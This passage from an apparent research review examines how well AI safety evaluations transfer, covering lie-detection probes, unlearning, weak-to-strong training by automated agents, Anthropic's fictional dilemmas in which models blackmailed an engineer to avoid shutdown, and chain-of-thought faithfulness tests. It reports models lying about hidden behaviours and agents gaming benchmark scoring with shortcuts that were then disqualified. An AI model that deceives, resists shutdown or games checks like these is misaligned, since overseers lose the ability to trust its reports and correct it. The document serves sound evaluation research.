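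In the hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although its earlier answers showed that it knows. The benchmark's probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset, so it usually ranked honest replies as more suspicious than lies. A probe trained the same way on a middle layer ranked them well, but flagged none of the lies at its threshold.

The probe failed on this dataset, but a very simple rule does well on it. For Llama, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, and a rule that flags every such denial has an AUROC of 0.916. A new detector could therefore look like a major improvement on this dataset just by responding to the phrase "I do not know".

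Al Zami and colleagues removed this shortcut by keeping only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. Their main detectors compared a model's activations when it played deceptive characters with those when it played honest ones. On Llama's identical replies, these detectors did no better than random directions. Another detector compared questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, each followed by the same denial. It separated the identical lies and honest replies on two of the four models and narrowly on a third. This test controls only for the reply, since the lies and honest denials still answer different questions.

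Some of the labels may also be wrong. In a related Liars' Bench dataset, the lies are wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics. When Cooney and colleagues had another AI check Llama's replies, it disagreed with the answer marked correct for 34 percent of the lies and 13 percent of the honest replies. The checker can be wrong too, but some of the "lies" may well be true.

### Scripted lies and chosen lies

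Whether a false statement counts as deception also depends on why the model makes it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, borrow a distinction from research on animals. An opossum that plays dead is following an instinct, while a poker player who bluffs is trying to change what an opponent believes, and would behave differently against an opponent who had seen the cards. The deception that most worries safety researchers is like the bluff. A model that gives wrong answers because its training paired them with a trigger phrase may be more like the opossum, and so may the sleeper agents that Anthropic's two-sentence detector caught.

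In many datasets, researchers effectively script the lie by giving the model a role. One prompt from MASK, a well-known honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent who must reassure the President after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions, including "I snap to attention". When asked who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. An actor who says false lines isn't trying to fool the audience, so a detector of deceptive intent might be right not to flag these role-played lies.

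A prompt can also change what the model believes, or at least how it consistently behaves. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini kept up this identity so persistently that they think "I am Qwen" is better described as a sincere mistake than a lie. In other cases, a wrong answer may be a kind of compliance. In an early version of one Liars' Bench dataset, a user building a bioweapon asked for a single letter as the answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then said it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan, which a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to reveal.

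Smith and colleagues recommend identifying deliberate lies by changing what the listener appears to know and checking whether the model adapts. They also consider simpler methods, such as looking for any statement the model believes to be false, regardless of intent, but researchers would still have to establish what the model believes. Researchers could also look for an intention to deceive in the model's written reasoning, but labels based on that reasoning would miss any model that deceives without writing its intention down.

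### From one kind of lie to another

Despite these problems, detectors trained on scripted lies sometimes work on other kinds. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies that Llama 3.1 70B was instructed to tell with spontaneous lies, which it told because a scenario gave it a reason to. A probe trained on instructed lies had a balanced accuracy of 1.000, the maximum, on instructed lies. On spontaneous lies, the best such probe scored 0.893, modestly below the 0.934 of a probe trained on spontaneous lies. A probe trained on spontaneous lies scored 0.980 on instructed ones, so training on the harder data transferred better.

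The loss was much larger when the probe had to tell invented facts from omitted ones. After training on instructed lies, it recognised only 16 percent of spontaneous fabrications and classed most of them as honest or as omissions. A probe trained on spontaneous lies recognised 92.5 percent. The study covers one model, and even the spontaneous lies came from AI-written scenarios designed to invite them.

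*Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with a perfect AUROC, and that probes carried over between role-play and a bluffing game. The game explicitly told the model to make the user believe something false, so both kinds of lie were instructed. Controls for reply length gave mixed results. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* found weaker evidence that probes can specialise. The probe for a particular kind of deception was among the three best at detecting it in only 8 of 16 cases. Many probes did well on some kinds, such as hoaxes, which could mean that different lies share a signal or that those examples were easy.

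The censored Chinese models produce falsehoods that no researcher scripted, and simple probes worked well on them. But Casademunt and colleagues left out replies where their measures of honesty disagreed, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

Cooney and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They first tested detectors on lies that prompts induced in 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. Detection tended to be better in more capable models, so for this kind of lie, results on weak models did not overstate performance on stronger ones. They then trained 13 models to lie about hidden behaviours. One set assumes that the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

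The table compares prompted and trained lies on the same underlying models. The "Did you lie?" detector is a probe on the model's answer to that question. The last detector classifies a reply by the pattern in the model's answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions asked afterward.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
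|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Apollo's probe still ranked the trained lies fairly well, but its threshold had become almost useless. To check whether training hides lies from detectors, the researchers prompted an ordinary model to keep the same secret about gender. Apollo's probe and the unrelated questions were again near chance, so they had trouble detecting this kind of lie whether the model was trained or prompted to tell it. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training caused its decline.

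A language model that read the liars' written reasoning did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which gave this method an advantage. They had to confirm the belief because a model might have learned only to repeat a denial. In the female version of an earlier model organism built around the same secret, the model assumed the user was male 23 percent of the time.

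To prove that a model is lying, a tester needs some other way to find out what it believes, which is already a form of lie detection. Any test with verified lies therefore includes only lies that at least one method can expose, and these may be easier to detect than the rest.

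## Do training methods that succeed on small models or narrow benchmarks carry over?

When testers find that a model gives deceptive or flattering answers, its developer usually tries to correct the flaw with further training. Researchers develop these training methods on small models, where an attempt takes minutes or hours, and judge them by benchmark scores. A method that succeeds there may have no effect on a larger model, or it may raise the benchmark score without correcting the flaw elsewhere.

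### Forgetting that a filter could imitate

Research on unlearning ran into the problem of narrow benchmarks early. Unlearning methods try to remove a body of knowledge from a trained model, such as facts useful for making biological weapons, usually by fine-tuning. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker et al., 2024) showed that, on the benchmarks of the time, prompting the model to avoid the topic or filtering its output did about as well as fine-tuning. Filtering leaves all the knowledge in the model, so a method's good score on these benchmarks doesn't establish that it removed any.

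A second paper by Thaker and colleagues that year, *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks Are Weak Measures of Progress*, made small, harmless changes to popular benchmarks, such as asking about forgotten and retained material in the same prompt. In some cases the supposedly forgotten information came back, and in others the model had lost much more of what it was meant to keep than the original test indicated.

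Later work used tests that an output filter would fail. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about biological threats from the training data, then tried to teach the finished models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 300 million tokens of this retraining, over ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods did. They could still use dangerous information given in the prompt.

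### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to train models that are more capable than they are. Weak-to-strong training imitates this situation with two language models. A small model, the teacher, labels the training examples and gets some of them wrong. A stronger model, the student, is then trained on those labels. Researchers hope the student will learn the intended task without copying the teacher's mistakes.

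The usual measure of success is performance gap recovered (PGR). If $s_{\text{weak}}$ is the teacher's score, $s_{\text{student}}$ the score of the student it trained, and $s_{\text{true}}$ the score of the same student trained on correct labels, then

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{s_{\text{student}}-s_{\text{weak}}}{s_{\text{true}}-s_{\text{weak}}}.$$

Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the student would reach 80 percent with correct labels. PGR is the share of that gap the student closes when it trains on the teacher's labels instead, so a student that reaches 65 percent has a PGR of 0.25. PGR doesn't depend on how the student got its score. A student that ignored the teacher and reached 65 percent some other way would have the same PGR.

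### Nine AI researchers and one dataset

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine AI agents look for better weak-to-strong methods. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, the student a newer one with 4 billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the human researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. In five days, and for about $18,000, the agents reached 0.97. (One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.93, used contrast-consistent search to find examples on which the teacher was probably wrong.)

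The agents never saw the test labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so some of the gain may come from picking the best of many attempts. As a stricter check, the researchers took two of the agents' methods to new datasets, where the student had to judge whether a maths solution or a piece of code was correct. They adjusted settings but didn't change the methods. Anthropic's April 2026 summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, still twice the human baseline. The other method got 0.75 on maths but made performance on code worse. Wen and colleagues explain that it relies heavily on the student's own guesses before training, which were much poorer on code.

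The two new datasets also had a weakness. Agents working directly on them found ways to score well without the teacher or any hidden knowledge in the student. One agent noticed that the most common answer to each maths problem was usually right and told the student to choose it. On code, agents wrote tests and ran the programs. They also worked out which solutions came from the same AI model, since some models were right more often than others. Anthropic disqualified these entries. The researchers had already removed the giveaways they could think of, but none of them had predicted these tricks.

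Harder test questions didn't expose the tricks either. The maths test included problems from a competition that was not in the training data, but the most common answer is often correct on those problems too, so the shortcut still worked. Testing on different data reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on that data. The 0.94 on maths is better evidence than these disqualified scores, because the agents chose that method while working on chat data and can't have designed it around the maths shortcut.

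### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers also tried one method on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system and data about which replies people find helpful. The best version improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the range of random variation.

Anthropic's summary says the trial used the agents' most effective method, but the technical report describes a different one, with a PGR of 0.78 on the small models. So the trial doesn't show how the method with a PGR of 0.97 would have performed.

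The method that they did try works by correcting the teacher's labels. It asks the untrained student which reply is better, in several wordings and with the replies in both orders, and treats the result as prior odds. It also estimates how reliable the teacher is on examples of each kind. If the teacher prefers reply A, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\text{odds}(A\mid\text{label }A)=\text{odds}_{\text{student}}(A)\times\frac{P(\text{label }A\mid A\text{ is better})}{P(\text{label }A\mid B\text{ is better})}.$$

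The student trains on the corrected labels, and then the method re-estimates everything using the student's new predictions.

Suppose the teacher's preference for A multiplies the odds of A by 2. If the student's own odds are 4 to 1 for B, the combined odds are 2 to 1 for B, and the method changes the label to B. If the student's odds are only 1.1 to 1 for B, the label stays A. On the Sonnet data, the base model's preferences were too weak to correct many of the teacher's labels.

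Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the preferences poorly, because they asked the model for a single letter, A or B, without letting it reason first. This is plausible, and one trial of one idea is weak evidence that the agents' methods generally fail at scale. But the researchers also write that the agents tend to exploit structure specific to the models and data they are given, and that a method carries over only if that structure is present again. The other method's failure on code fits that description well.

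### Ten alignment failures

A larger study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), had better results. It used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to try to fix ten flaws, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. In each attempt, an agent could train a model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and it was not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

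For each flaw, the agents tried to raise the score on three to five benchmarks at once. The score on benchmark $b$ was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed,

$$c_b=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{untrained}_b}{1-\text{untrained}_b},$$

and the overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that left even one benchmark unimproved got zero. (This looks like PGR, but here the upper reference point is perfection and the lower one is the untrained model, so the figures from the two studies can't be compared.)

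The researchers then checked the leading methods in three ways:

- On a benchmark that the agents had never been told about, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten flaws.
- In audits where another AI invented fresh scenarios and talked to the model for up to five turns, the chosen method did better than the untrained model on almost every flaw and length of conversation.
- When the researchers applied the chosen methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger, the gains on the unseen benchmarks persisted.

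Few methods in this field have passed as many checks. All three checks support the claim that the methods work in new settings, but they compare the trained model only with one that had no such training, so they don't show whether a simpler method would have carried over just as well. A model 4.7 times larger than a very small one is also much smaller than the models companies sell.

Some of the gains came with losses in other abilities. The agents' methods had to pass a check on general ability, but the tests were small, so the check could detect only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten flaws, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

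A further experiment came closer to a commercial setting. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples. The trained model scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model. But here the agent was working to improve the audit score itself. The result suggests that agents can search for fixes on a large model. It doesn't show whether fixes found on a small model carry over to a large one.

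### What made the difference

An experiment by Chen and colleagues helps explain why their methods carried over. They gave a team of agents a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model wrongly obeys instructions hidden in a document or web page. The winning method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that the agents hadn't worked on, it closed 2.0 percent of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9 percent).

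They repeated this with jailbreaks, giving each of three teams one benchmark. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but on the other benchmarks the winners scored, on average, within 0.03 of the untrained model. The agents, their tools and the models they trained were the same kind as in the main study, so the number of benchmarks is the most likely reason for the difference. In the April study, the agents had developed their methods on one dataset.

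The April and August studies also differed in what the agents submitted. In April they submitted predictions, so they could work out a test label by changing one answer and watching the score. In August they had to submit a trained model, which prevents this. The problems differed too. A weak-to-strong method needs a student that already knows more than its teacher and can be made to show it, and the trial on Sonnet had trouble meeting this requirement. Training a model to resist flattery doesn't require such a student.

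A model can score better on jailbreak benchmarks by refusing more of everything, the same weakness that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found in refusal benchmarks. Chen and colleagues therefore separately checked whether models refused harmless requests. On one benchmark, the methods that failed this check closed 80.1 percent of the gap, compared with 28.6 percent for those that passed. On another, the figures were 95.2 and 43.1 percent. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, every attempt that outscored the eventual winner was disqualified for refusing too many harmless requests.

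### Is the best score worth having?

If a higher benchmark score means a safer model, the top-scoring methods should also do best in the audits. Chen and colleagues tested this for two flaws by auditing four methods from different places in the benchmark ranking. Audit scores run from 1 (safest) to 10.

| Place in the benchmark ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
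| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The benchmarks separated poor methods from decent ones, but a method from the middle of the ranking gave nearly all the benefit, and methods with higher scores did little or no better. The method at the bottom had a slightly positive benchmark score but left the model more deceptive than before.

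Four methods per flaw are too few to be sure of the trend's shape, and Chen and colleagues leave the explanation open. There may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, or models this small may be unable to get much safer. The benefit may also keep growing, but too slowly for this experiment to detect.

### Simple methods against complex ones

The agents' more complicated methods tended to score higher, but they also tended to come later in each run, when the agents had learned more, so complexity may not explain the higher scores. When Chen and colleagues compared methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed. Methods with more training data generally didn't score higher.

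However, very simple methods performed worse. For flattery, the researchers repeated the search but restricted what the agents could use. Plain fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good answers. Self-distillation adds a term that keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of a frozen copy of itself. The table gives the percentage of the gap that the best method closed. Its middle columns show two of the benchmarks. One tests whether the model changes its praise or criticism to match what the user wants to hear, and the other is built on posts by people asking whether they were in the wrong.

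| What the agents could use | Feedback on users' work | Who was in the wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning, public data only | 41.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Plain fine-tuning, any permitted data | 37.0 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| Fine-tuning with self-distillation | 61.9 | 12.9 | 18.7 |
| Any method | 67.7 | 33.3 | 26.4 |

Plain fine-tuning with public data achieves 60 percent of what the unrestricted search does on the feedback benchmark, but less than 5 percent on the harder one. The elaborate methods did add something in this case, but a reader who saw only the feedback results would miss most of that benefit and might well decide that they aren't worth the trouble.

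Adding only self-distillation achieved 71 percent of the overall score reached by unrestricted methods. Most of the unrestricted methods also edited activations, typically to make the frozen copy less prone to flattery before the model learned from it. These comparisons cover one flaw in one small model, with one run each, and Chen and colleagues didn't audit the results. The top half of the ranking gained little in the other audits, so it would be useful to audit these results too and see whether the elaborate methods still lead.

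### Training on cases like the test

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes did terrible things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to fix this. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in an average of 22 percent of test cases across scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime.

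The team first tried the obvious remedy, which was to train on similar dilemmas. They generated thousands, each giving the AI a goal and an unethical way to reach it, and kept the transcripts in which Claude did not take the unethical option. They then tried versions in which Claude also explained its ethical reasoning. Finally, they tried conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice.

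| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The bottom two rows show equally good results on the test itself. But on a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misbehaviour, the model trained on advice did best of all the models compared, while training on similar dilemmas had not reduced misbehaviour.

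Kutasov and colleagues draw a conclusion that bears on any benchmark. Training on cases like the test makes it harder to detect misalignment without doing much to reduce it. A badly aligned model becomes likelier to pass, which weakens the evidence from a pass. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on such dilemmas, almost never blackmails anyone in the test. In situations far from its training, it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. (The two models differ in other ways as well, so this comparison is only suggestive.)

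The quality of the answers in the advice data mattered at least as much as how different the data was from the test. To make the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When the team left out that step, the misbehaviour rate on the test was 19 percent, barely better than with no extra training. Kutasov and colleagues think the advice teaches Claude how to reason about ethics, but they say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

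### Training on documents about AI

Other researchers have tried to influence a model's behaviour by adding documents about AI to its pretraining data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of such text and found that documents about misbehaving AIs made the models behave worse.

OpenAI tried to repeat this at a larger scale in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, using 230,000 of the same documents and a model about the size of its o4-mini. It trained one copy of the model on documents about AIs that behave well, another on documents about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. It then trained all three in reasoning, with maths and coding problems.

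On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. In more realistic chats, the copy that had read about bad AIs mostly behaved as well as the one that had read about good AIs, and both did at least as well as the copy that had read about neither. When the models worked as agents, they did not differ significantly on average, so a researcher who used only the multiple-choice questions would have reported a success that didn't carry over to the other tests.

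Besides changing the model's size, OpenAI added the documents after the main training instead of during it, and deliberately left out any safety training afterwards. Kutasov and colleagues also used documents, some about Claude's constitution and some telling stories of AIs that act admirably. These reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, and in a later experiment the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through further reinforcement learning. The reasons their documents gave for good behaviour may not explain why the benefits lasted, because the documents in OpenAI's experiment also explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. The later training may matter more, since Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers.

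Some evidence suggests that documents can change what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about their intended values, then gave them identical training in good behaviour. The models could end up with different values depending on the documents. Like the training levels in CoinRun, a set of good examples fits more than one goal, and the documents seem to influence which one a model learns.

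Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on all its commercial models since Claude Opus 4.5, and Kutasov and colleagues report improvements. But Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Understanding how training generalizes is now one of his Anthropic team's research priorities.

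## How much should a claim from an easy benchmark be discounted?

No agreed formula converts a score on an easy benchmark into a level of confidence about larger systems. A likelihood ratio would do this, but calculating it requires knowing how often methods that fail at scale pass the test, and nobody knows that. A reader can still discount the claim in four steps that others can check: subtract what a simple method already achieves, see how much the score changes when researchers build the test another way, allow for the number of attempts behind the reported result, and judge how much the test differs from the system that matters. The first three steps require only arithmetic.

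### Subtracting what a simple method achieves

Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, define a convenient measure called simple baseline strength (SBS):

$$\text{SBS}=\frac{\text{baseline}-\text{trivial}}{\text{method}-\text{trivial}}.$$

The terms are the scores of the simple baseline, the trivial predictor and the new method. An SBS of 0 means that the baseline is no better than the trivial predictor, and 1 means that it matches the new method. For the invented flattery detector, SBS is 0.44/0.45, or 0.98, so counting words gives 98 percent of the detector's improvement over guessing.

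The researchers took 36 prediction tasks from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals, each of which had introduced a deep-learning method. An AI model, Claude Opus 5, then wrote a baseline for each task as a single script that used no pretrained networks or graphics processor and had 30 minutes to run. The median baseline recovered 95.5 percent of the published method's lead over the trivial predictor. On 12 tasks, the typical baseline matched or beat the published score. The mean recovery was lower, at 85.7 percent, partly because the baselines recovered less than half of the lead on six tasks.

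These were scientific tasks, such as predicting which mutations change a gene's activity, so the 95.5 percent figure may not hold for safety research. The baselines were also not always simple, since 47 of the 157 scripts that produced a score used a neural-network library. But the study shows that a strong baseline can take as little as half an hour of computing, so safety researchers have little excuse for omitting one.

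The measure can be applied to *Pando*, a safety benchmark in which a tester predicts a model's yes-or-no decisions from ten examples. On models that gave no explanations, the tester scored 75.0 percent without a tool, which is 25 points above guessing if guessing scores 50 percent. With relevance patching, the tester scored 79.7 percent, a lead of 29.7 points, so SBS is 25/29.7, or 0.84. With the logit lens, the score was 74.6 percent, so SBS is 25/24.6, or 1.02. The tool therefore accounts for about a sixth of the lead over guessing with relevance patching and none of it with the logit lens.

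The 0.84 figure depends on how hard the hidden rules are. SBS is 0.95 for rules that use one fact, 0.84 for two facts, 0.69 for three and 0.67 for four. We would expect this pattern if easy rules leave a good tool little to add. The ratio also becomes less reliable when all the scores are close to chance. With four-fact rules, relevance patching's score has a margin of error of 2.3 points, and shifting the score by that much in either direction puts SBS anywhere from 0.55 to 0.85.

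The choice of baseline matters even more. If the baseline copies the decision from the most similar known case, SBS for relevance patching is 0.51, and the tool looks very useful. If the baseline is the program that votes among random decision trees, SBS is 0.91. The fairest baseline is usually the strongest simple method that doesn't use what is being tested, although the voting program has the advantage of being built around the form the rule takes.

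Ellington and colleagues warn that SBS depends on the trivial predictor and the metric, and that equal steps in SBS need not be equally useful. If a baseline is right 98 percent of the time and a new monitor 99 percent, SBS is again 0.98, but the monitor makes half as many mistakes, which could matter a lot to a company that checks millions of conversations. A high SBS is a reason to doubt that the test can distinguish the two methods, but it isn't evidence that the new one is bad.

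### Building the test another way

A single test gives one score, but researchers could usually have built it in several equally reasonable ways. Zhong and colleagues built several versions, with models that explained their decisions truthfully, falsely or not at all. If the baseline is the better of asking the model and using no tool, the SBS for relevance patching is 1.08 with true explanations, 0.89 with none and 0.87 with false ones. Researchers who had tested only truthful models would have concluded that the tool adds nothing.

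The usual error bars leave out this kind of variation. Suppose a method's true score varies between versions of a test with a standard deviation of $\sigma_v$, and single items vary with a standard deviation of $s$. With $K$ versions and $n$ items in each, the standard error of the average score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_v^2}{K}+\frac{s^2}{Kn}}.$$

Adding items to each version shrinks only the right-hand term. If $\sigma_v$ is 10 percentage points and $s$ is 50, then 1,000 items from one version give a standard error of 10.1 points, and 100,000 items from that version still give 10.0. Spreading the original 1,000 items over seven versions reduces the standard error to 4.1.

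Readers can't calculate $\sigma_v$ from a paper that reports only one version, but they can borrow a value from a similar study and treat the published error bars as too narrow. If one version is much closer to real conditions than the others, readers should use its result rather than the average over versions. For activation oracles in *The Model Organism Lottery*, a reader who cares about flaws from ordinary training should start from the 10.8 percent for the most realistic recipe, not the 41.1 percent average.

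### Allowing for the number of attempts

Researchers rarely report the first thing they try. Picking the best of several variants makes a pass weaker evidence, as in the earlier example of the team with ten variants, and it also inflates the score itself, because the winner among equally good variants is likely to be one that got lucky. Suppose each of $k$ variants has a true accuracy of $p$, and the team tests them all on the same $n$ items. The winner's score then exceeds its true accuracy by about

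$$e_k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)(1-\rho)}{n}}.$$

Here $e_k$ is the expected value of the largest of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. The correlation $\rho$ measures how much the variants tend to succeed and fail on the same items. The table gives the inflation in percentage points when the true accuracy is 75 percent and the variants are independent.

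| Items in the test | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Variants of one method usually make many of the same mistakes. If $\rho$ is 0.8, every figure in the table falls by a little more than half. Papers often don't report how many variants the researchers tried, but a rough guess is good enough, because going from 10 variants to 100 increases the inflation by only about 60 percent.

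Real leaderboards show inflation of a similar size. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate it by resampling. They draw $m$ of a benchmark's $N$ tasks at random, find the model that scores highest on them, and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the draw. They average this difference over thousands of draws and multiply by $\sqrt{m/N}$, because a small draw is noisier than the full benchmark. On 14 benchmarks of language models' abilities, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest correction was on a benchmark with 50 tasks and 81 models. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

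To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half many times, picked the winner on one half and scored it again on the other. The average gap between the winner's two scores was 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. On SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, they estimate that the leaders' scores are 0.9 points too high. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. The correction covers only luck in which tasks the benchmark contains. It doesn't adjust for a team tuning its system to the benchmark or hiding its worse results.

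Publishing only the best result can raise a model's ranking even when the candidates are identical. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, submitted two identical copies of a model to Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. A company that tested both privately and published only the higher score could have gained several places without improving its model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports that Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4.

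The simplest remedy is to choose the winner on one part of the data and score it on another. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds a reporting method on this idea and compares it with the usual practice of picking the best prompt and reporting its score on the same questions. Scores from the usual practice averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference value, depending on the subject and the search method. Some of this gap exists because the reference averages over several prompts instead of using only the best. In one set of 44 comparisons on legal questions, the usual practice and the reference agreed only 15 times on whether the search had helped.

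*Pando*'s results also need a correction, because Zhong and colleagues tried 18 variants and reported the best from each family of tools. Their margin of error implies a standard error of about 1.3 points for relevance patching's average score. If all 18 variants were equally good and their errors independent, the winner would gain about 2.3 points from luck, half of relevance patching's 4.7-point lead over using no tool. The inflation is probably much smaller, since every variant was tested on the same models and decisions. Relevance patching also led in all three sets of 240 models, by 6.4, 4.7 and 3.7 points, and luck on one set wouldn't help it on another. So most of the lead over using no tool is probably real, though the lead over the voting program is only 2.6 points even before any correction.

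### Judging the distance to the target

A difference between a toy environment and a real system matters if the method's mechanism depends on something the real system lacks. Most differences don't matter, and a list of all of them would be endless.

In *Pando*, the model's whole decision is one word, "yes" or "no", and relevance patching analyses that word. The prompt also names every fact that the rule uses. The mechanism doesn't obviously require a small model, so size alone is a fairly weak reason for doubt. A bigger concern is that a real model might reach its decision over several pages of reasoning, or rely on something the prompt only implies.

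A reader can make this judgement easier to check by giving each condition a probability. For a real audit, the reader might give a probability of 0.7 that the decision depends on only a few words, 0.6 that the input states the relevant facts, and 0.9 that the method works on a larger model. If the conditions are independent and the method needs all of them, it has about a 0.38 chance of working. These numbers are guesses, but a critic can say which one is wrong and why.

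This is possible only if somebody knows why the method works. One weak-to-strong method from the project that reached 0.97 on small models needs a student with fairly strong preferences of its own. Claude Sonnet 4's preferences were weak, so the method's failure there makes sense in hindsight and might have been predictable. Nobody is sure why attainable utility preservation works, so any difference from the toy environment could be the one that matters, and the discount should be larger.

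### Some claims need less support than others

All four steps apply in full to a claim that a method will work at scale. A claim that some failure can occur needs much less support. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin prove that a program can stay competent while pursuing the wrong goal. One clear case is enough, so it doesn't matter that the game was easy or how many other games the researchers tried beforehand. But we can't infer from that case how often the failure would happen in systems people use, and a claim about frequency needs the same support as any other claim about transfer.

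Failing an easy test that should suit a method lowers confidence in the method far more than passing the test raises it. This is why the poor results of most tools in *Pando* matter.

Successes and failures in a toy environment can both be artefacts, and an easy test does not always suit the method, so readers cannot simply distrust the successes and believe the failures.

### When an easy test makes a method look worse

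Reasoning models write out their thinking, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether people can trust it, since reading it could be an easy way to catch misbehaviour. A model first gets a hard multiple-choice question wrong, then sees it again with a clue, such as a line of code that gives away the answer. If the model now answers correctly without mentioning the clue, Anthropic counts its chain of thought as unfaithful. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was faithful 60 percent of the time with one kind of clue and never with another.

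METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, re-examined these tests in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) and found that some of the failures might not be real. It gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 the same 198 science questions twice without a clue. Of the 52 questions the model first got wrong, it got 16 right the second time. In the original tests, each of these 16 changes could have looked like secret use of a clue. Anthropic's later work corrects for random guessing among all the options, but a model that can rule out one or two options will guess right more often than the correction assumes. Small changes in how the clue appeared also changed the scores.

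The clues were also so easy that a model could use them without writing out any reasoning. METR therefore collected maths problems with whole-number answers that are almost impossible to guess, and used only those that a model had failed in all ten attempts. It wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One of them, in a note about a software change, gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. To measure difficulty, METR asked each model to decode the clues with no written reasoning.

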